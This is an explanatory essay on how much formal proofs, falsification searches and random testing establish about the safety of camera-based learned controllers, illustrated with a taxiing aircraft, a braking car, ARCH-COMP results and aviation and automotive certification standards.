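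The braking proofs on the older generator allow even less variation, because they confine each of its four latent variables to ±0.01. If the generator had been trained on latent values from −1 to 1, as the taxiing one was, the proofs would cover a hundred-millionth of the training volume. Volume is a poor measure of visual variety, but the range is clearly small, and Cai and colleagues say wider ranges will require further improvements in scalability.

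The colour world model covers every height of the sun, but its pictures still come from 240 recorded drives in a single simulated town.

### The value of a complete search

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a system that is safe with the generator may not be safe in the real world, but they defend the approach as an analysis "beyond just simulations and tests". Unlike simulation, which checks only selected runs, the proof covers every starting state and image within the stated model, including combinations that no search would try.

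This defence is strongest when errors in the surrogate's pictures have little effect on the controller. The proof for the taxiing aircraft uses the pictures only to compute a range of steering angles for each cell (−8.4 to −7.8 degrees in the earlier example). If the real camera leads to −8.0 degrees, the proof covers that step, however unrealistic the generated pictures look. If it leads to −7.5 degrees, the proof no longer applies, though the aircraft may well be safe. So a surrogate proof holds for the real aircraft if the physics is right and every real command stays within the range for its cell. Engineers can test the commands on recorded pictures, but then they rely on an error bound measured on samples, as perception contracts do.

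If the model leaves out a condition that changes the commands, even a complete verification of the model does not cover that condition. A search in a simulator that lacks the condition would miss it too, but simulators usually include more of the world than a surrogate does. For instance, the flight simulator rendered the shadow that disturbed Boeing's TaxiNet. A generator trained on images without that shadow would probably not have produced it, so the proof could have succeeded even though the shadow disturbs TaxiNet.

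On the grey braking grid, Cai and colleagues had already found all but one of the unsafe cells by simulation, and Akinwande and colleagues found the last one by searching too. The proofs turned a well-supported guess about the remaining cells into a certainty, but only for a car that sees through a generator with a structural similarity of 0.449. With two state variables and such a narrow range of pictures, sampling was already nearly sufficient. Completeness should be more useful in larger systems, where samples are sparse, but the proofs can't yet handle those systems. For the braking car, a better match between the surrogate and a real camera would strengthen the case for safety more than a proof of the last undecided cells.

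## What a search that finds no failure establishes

A falsifier that uses up its budget without finding a counterexample has shown only that the runs it tried were safe. Whether we can conclude anything about the other runs depends on how the falsifier chose the ones it tried.

An optimising search places most of its runs near earlier ones with low robustness values. If those values lead it to a situation where the system is only just safe, it may use nearly all of its 1,500 runs on small variations of that situation and never test the stretch of runway where the aircraft fails. No finite number of runs guarantees that the search covers the whole input space.

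An optimiser steers towards failures, so its runs aren't a random sample. Finding 50 failures in 100 runs therefore doesn't show that the failure rate is 50%, nor does finding none show that the rate is low.

### Failures that one falsifier finds and another misses

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared four falsifiers, two optimisers from the tool Breach and two from S-TaLiRo, on nine industrial control systems with both conventional and learned controllers. Each falsifier had 30 attempts per controller, with up to 300 simulations per attempt. For each falsifier, there was at least one controller on which all 30 attempts found no failure but another falsifier found one.

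A car engine's fuel-control system is the clearest case. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of 30. PPO, A2C and DDPG are the methods used to train three learned controllers.

| Falsifier | Conventional controller | PPO | A2C | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelder-Mead (Breach) | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| CMA-ES (Breach) | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
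| SOAR (S-TaLiRo) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nelder-Mead found a failure in the PPO controller after 6.8 simulations on average, while S-TaLiRo's simulated annealing found none in 9,000. None of the four falsifiers found a failure in the DDPG controller, in 36,000 simulations altogether. The DDPG controller may be safe, but an engineer who had used only S-TaLiRo would have thought the same of the PPO controller.

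This benchmark dates from 2021, and its controllers receive measurements instead of images. But newer tools still miss failures. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) presents a falsifier that fits a decision tree to earlier runs. It found failures in two systems that most tools in the 2024 ARCH-COMP competition had missed.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsifiers and a random-sampling baseline. Most had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Two of the requirements concern the gap between the last two cars in a line of five. The harder one to violate requires that, from any moment in the first 65 seconds, the gap will be at least 8 within a set time and stay there for five seconds. Random sampling found no violation in 15,000 simulations, but the falsifier ForeSee succeeded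 in eight of its ten attempts.

The other requirement is that the gap must keep returning to at least 15. Random sampling found a failure after only about 12 runs on average, while ForeSee found none in ten attempts. An engineer who trusted ForeSee because of its success on the first requirement would have missed a failure that a dozen random runs usually expose.

Khandait and colleagues declare no winner among the tools. Some tools cover only part of the benchmark set, and some need tuning for each problem. The organisers also check the counterexamples, because a tool can report a failure that isn't real. The check did not confirm some results from one tool, which evaluates the signals only at discrete times.

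The set of test problems is small. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, added five artificially generated systems because the field had too few benchmarks. None of the competition's systems has a camera. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues explain that the competition mainly compares tools by how many simulations they need to find a counterexample. This is a sensible comparison, but it doesn't measure how likely a tool is to miss a failure in a new system.

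### Counting random runs

Random testing finds fewer failures per run than a good optimiser, but a clean result has a definite meaning. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is

(1 − p)^n

If this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so we reject that value of p. The largest value we can't reject satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

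n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If one of the runs fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

For a target of one failure in a billion hours, setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁹ per hour gives n = 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would take 3.4 years. Any change to the network during that time would restart the count, unless the engineers could show that the earlier runs still applied.

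The formula also assumes that the test runs come from the same distribution as the runs in operation. In the 2026 competition, random sampling found no violation of the speed limit for the car with the automatic transmission in ten attempts of 1,500 runs each. For runs sampled this way, the failure rate is therefore below 3/15,000, or 0.02%, with 95% confidence.

That bound is valid for drivers who choose their throttle levels at random, which real drivers don't do. Full throttle from the start violates the requirement, and it is ordinary on a motorway slip road. GLLMPro, a falsifier that uses a language model to propose inputs, found a violation on its first simulation in all ten attempts.

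With a camera, the distribution also has to cover scenes. The taxiing aircraft's modelled probability of an error was 3% over two bright scenarios and 55% over two dark ones, so the overall rate depends heavily on how often the aircraft taxis in poor light. Engineers can look up the hours of daylight at an airport, but it is much harder to find out how often low sun falls on a worn centreline just after rain. Any scene that the simulator can't draw has zero probability in the test, even if it is common at the airport.

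The test samples may also not be independent. Ten thousand pictures from one sunny afternoon share the same light and shadows, so they provide far less evidence about how the system performs across weather conditions than ten thousand independent samples would.

### Estimating rare failure rates with fewer runs

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in operation. To correct for this, it weights each run by its probability in operation divided by its probability in the test.

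Suppose a certain low sun angle occurs in one taxiing run in 10,000 and makes the aircraft fail half the time. The true failure rate is then 0.00005. An engineer sampling runs at random needs about 6.7 million of them to estimate this rate with a relative standard error of 5.5%.

Instead, the engineer can use the low sun in half of the test runs. Each of those runs gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 runs, about 500 have the low sun and about 250 fail, so the estimate is

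250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005

This also has a standard error of about 5.5%, from 1,000 runs instead of 6.7 million.

The saving depends on the engineer already knowing how often low sun occurs and that it is the main cause of failure. If low sun occurs in one run in 1,000 rather than the assumed one in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake. Suppose instead that the assumed frequency is right, but a wet runway crossing is equally rare and dangerous, and the test includes it only at its natural frequency. The crossing has about one chance in ten of appearing in the 1,000 runs. If it doesn't appear, the estimate misses half the true failure rate and looks just as precise.

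Adaptive stress testing can help find the conditions to emphasise. It searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. Julian and colleagues used it on the taxiing aircraft, with disturbances to the images, and found more likely failures than their baseline methods did. These likelihoods depend on the analyst's choice of disturbance model. The search doesn't produce a failure rate by itself, because many less likely sequences may also lead to failure.

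Part-X, one of the methods in the 2026 competition, estimates the share of inputs that violate the requirement. It divides the input space into regions, fits a statistical model to the robustness values in each, and uses these models to decide where to sample next. It also uses them to compute 95% confidence bounds on the share of violating inputs. Its budget was 2,000 simulations.

For the transmission's speed limit, Part-X found a violation in every attempt and estimated the failing share at between 0 and 0.056%. Random testing would need about 5,400 runs without a violation to get an upper bound that low. The estimate is also consistent with the upper bound of 0.02% from the 15,000 random runs.

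Another requirement for the same transmission is that the car stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random sampling found a violation after 74 runs on average, which suggests that a little over 1% of inputs fail. Part-X also found violations in all ten attempts, yet its published lower and upper bounds are both exactly zero. The upper bound can't be right, since random inputs violate the requirement so often.

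Khandait and colleagues publish these bounds without analysing them in depth. The statistical model is probably the cause, because gears are whole numbers and the robustness value jumps instead of changing gradually. An image classifier causes the same kind of jump when its label changes, so a perception component could lead to the same error. Part-X also gave an upper bound of zero for the five-car requirement, for which ForeSee found a violation in eight of ten attempts.

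### One missed cell out of 10,000

We can rarely check how much a search missed, because that requires a complete analysis of the same system. The braking car is an exception. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each of the 10,000 cells and found 3,463 unsafe cells. The complete analysis by Akinwande and colleagues found 3,464.

Under the 3/n rule, the result could have been much worse. A cell with 5,000 clean runs can still have a failing share of up to 0.06% at 95% confidence. If every cell that looked safe had been at that limit, sampling would have missed the failures in about 5% of them, or more than 300 cells.

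Sampling did so well because collisions were very rare in only a few of the unsafe cells. If 0.1% of the runs from a cell end in a collision, 5,000 simulations miss the failure less than 1% of the time. If only 0.01% of the runs do, the simulations miss it about 61% of the time. For this car, the outcome depends mainly on distance and speed, so the unsafe starting states form one large region with a fairly simple boundary. Collisions are likely to be that rare only in cells that this region barely overlaps.

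Akinwande and colleagues looked for such cells by adding a targeted search of up to five rounds, with 4,000 samples, to their own 5,000 samples per cell. But the proofs for the remaining 6,536 cells, not the search, showed that there were no more to find on this surrogate.

The same success is unlikely in larger systems. Cai and colleagues used 50 million simulations. A grid with four state variables would have 100 million cells, so that many simulations would provide one for every two cells. Keeping 5,000 per cell would take 500 billion simulations.

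The unsafe region may also be much harder to hit. If a failure requires six independent conditions, each holding over a tenth of its range, about one random run in a million meets all six. A 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once would then require about 3 million runs.

A search that draws latent values independently at every step can also miss crashes that require several bad images in a row. The braking surrogate's latent range is so narrow that its images hardly change, but with a wider range, one bad image might delay the braking slightly while ten in a row cause a crash. If a tenth of the latent values produce bad images, ten independent draws will all be bad only once in 10 billion attempts, but real fog can easily spoil ten consecutive images. An engineer can address this by keeping the conditions fixed during a run or by letting an optimiser choose the whole sequence.

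The colour version of the benchmark does not yet allow a second check, because nobody knows whether its undecided cells contain failures that the samples missed.

### Combining search and proof

A search that finds no failure would be more informative if it also proved part of the input space safe, because the engineer would then know exactly which part remained unproven. Several methods work towards this by using reachability analysis to guide the search.

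*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies the idea to control programs with many branches. A program that can take one of three branches in each control cycle has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences over 20 cycles. *RampoNN* analyses these sequences in groups.

RampoNN first works out the range of commands that each branch can produce. One neural network then predicts the machine's motion, and another computes the robustness value of the result. RampoNN bounds this value over a whole group of runs. If the lower bound is positive, every run in the group is safe and RampoNN discards the group. If the upper bound is negative, every run violates the requirement. Otherwise, the group is uncertain. An ordinary falsifier then searches the remaining groups for an actual violation, starting with the most promising.

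Loose bounds would leave almost every group uncertain. Tsujio and colleagues therefore build their networks from Bernstein polynomials, curves that always stay between their smallest and largest coefficients. If the coefficients are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the output lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the program can determine this without evaluating the curve at any point.

RampoNN cut the time needed to find violations by up to 98.27% on a water tank and an engine controller. Its verdicts that a system is safe rely on a known limit to the error of the network that predicts the system's motion, and Tsujio and colleagues assume this limit is given.

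RampoNN does not handle perception. It assumes that the command depends only on the current state, but a camera can deliver different pictures in the same state, and these can lead to different commands. To include a camera, RampoNN would have to bound the commands over all those pictures, which would require a surrogate or a perception contract.

FReaK, another falsifier, applies reachability analysis to a model that it learns from simulations. It needed very few simulations in the 2024 competition, according to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. But the learned model is only an approximation, so a search that finds no failure in it does not prove the original system safe. FReaK's competition results also don't involve perception.

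Akinwande and colleagues reverse the order, sampling first and then attempting proofs. The verifier cannot prove an unsafe cell safe, so any time it spends on one is wasted. Hard cells on the grey braking grid took an average of 16 minutes each, and at that rate the 3,464 unsafe cells would have taken more than 900 GPU-hours. This procedure includes perception only through the surrogate.

Dreossi and colleagues also narrow the search by computing a region of uncertainty for their braking car. Their method works with the actual image classifier, but it still samples scenes inside that region, so a search there that finds no failure has the same limits as any other.

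### Evidence for certification

The target of about one failure in a billion flight hours comes from American and European aviation authorities, whose guidance applies it to system failures that would be catastrophic for a large aeroplane. Manufacturers show that they meet the target by calculating from the failure rates of individual parts and from redundancy, rather than by flying for billions of hours. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion.

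The calculation does not hold if the failures have a common cause. Two perception networks trained on similar images may both misread the runway when the sun is low. Redundancy is still a standard remedy, and it is also used for cars. Song and colleagues cite the road-vehicle standards ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448 to support doubling or tripling components, and they suggest switching between learned and conventional controllers.

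For ordinary software, aviation authorities ask for evidence about its development, including requirements, reviews, and tests that trace back to the requirements. They do not normally accept a measured failure rate instead. Evidence of this kind is hard to produce for a perception network because nobody can specify which images show a runway.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore proposed additional evidence, which it calls "learning assurance", in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Developers have to define the conditions in which the component will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They also have to show that the network performs well on new data and remains stable when its inputs change slightly. Formal methods can contribute to this evidence, but the paper does not require a proof of the whole camera loop for approval.

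For road vehicles, ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian. It distinguishes between known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Falsification is well suited to finding unknown scenarios and to testing whether a known one still causes a failure after a repair. To argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, developers also need evidence from representative driving. If that driving produces no failures, the 3/n rule shows how much of it a given claim requires.
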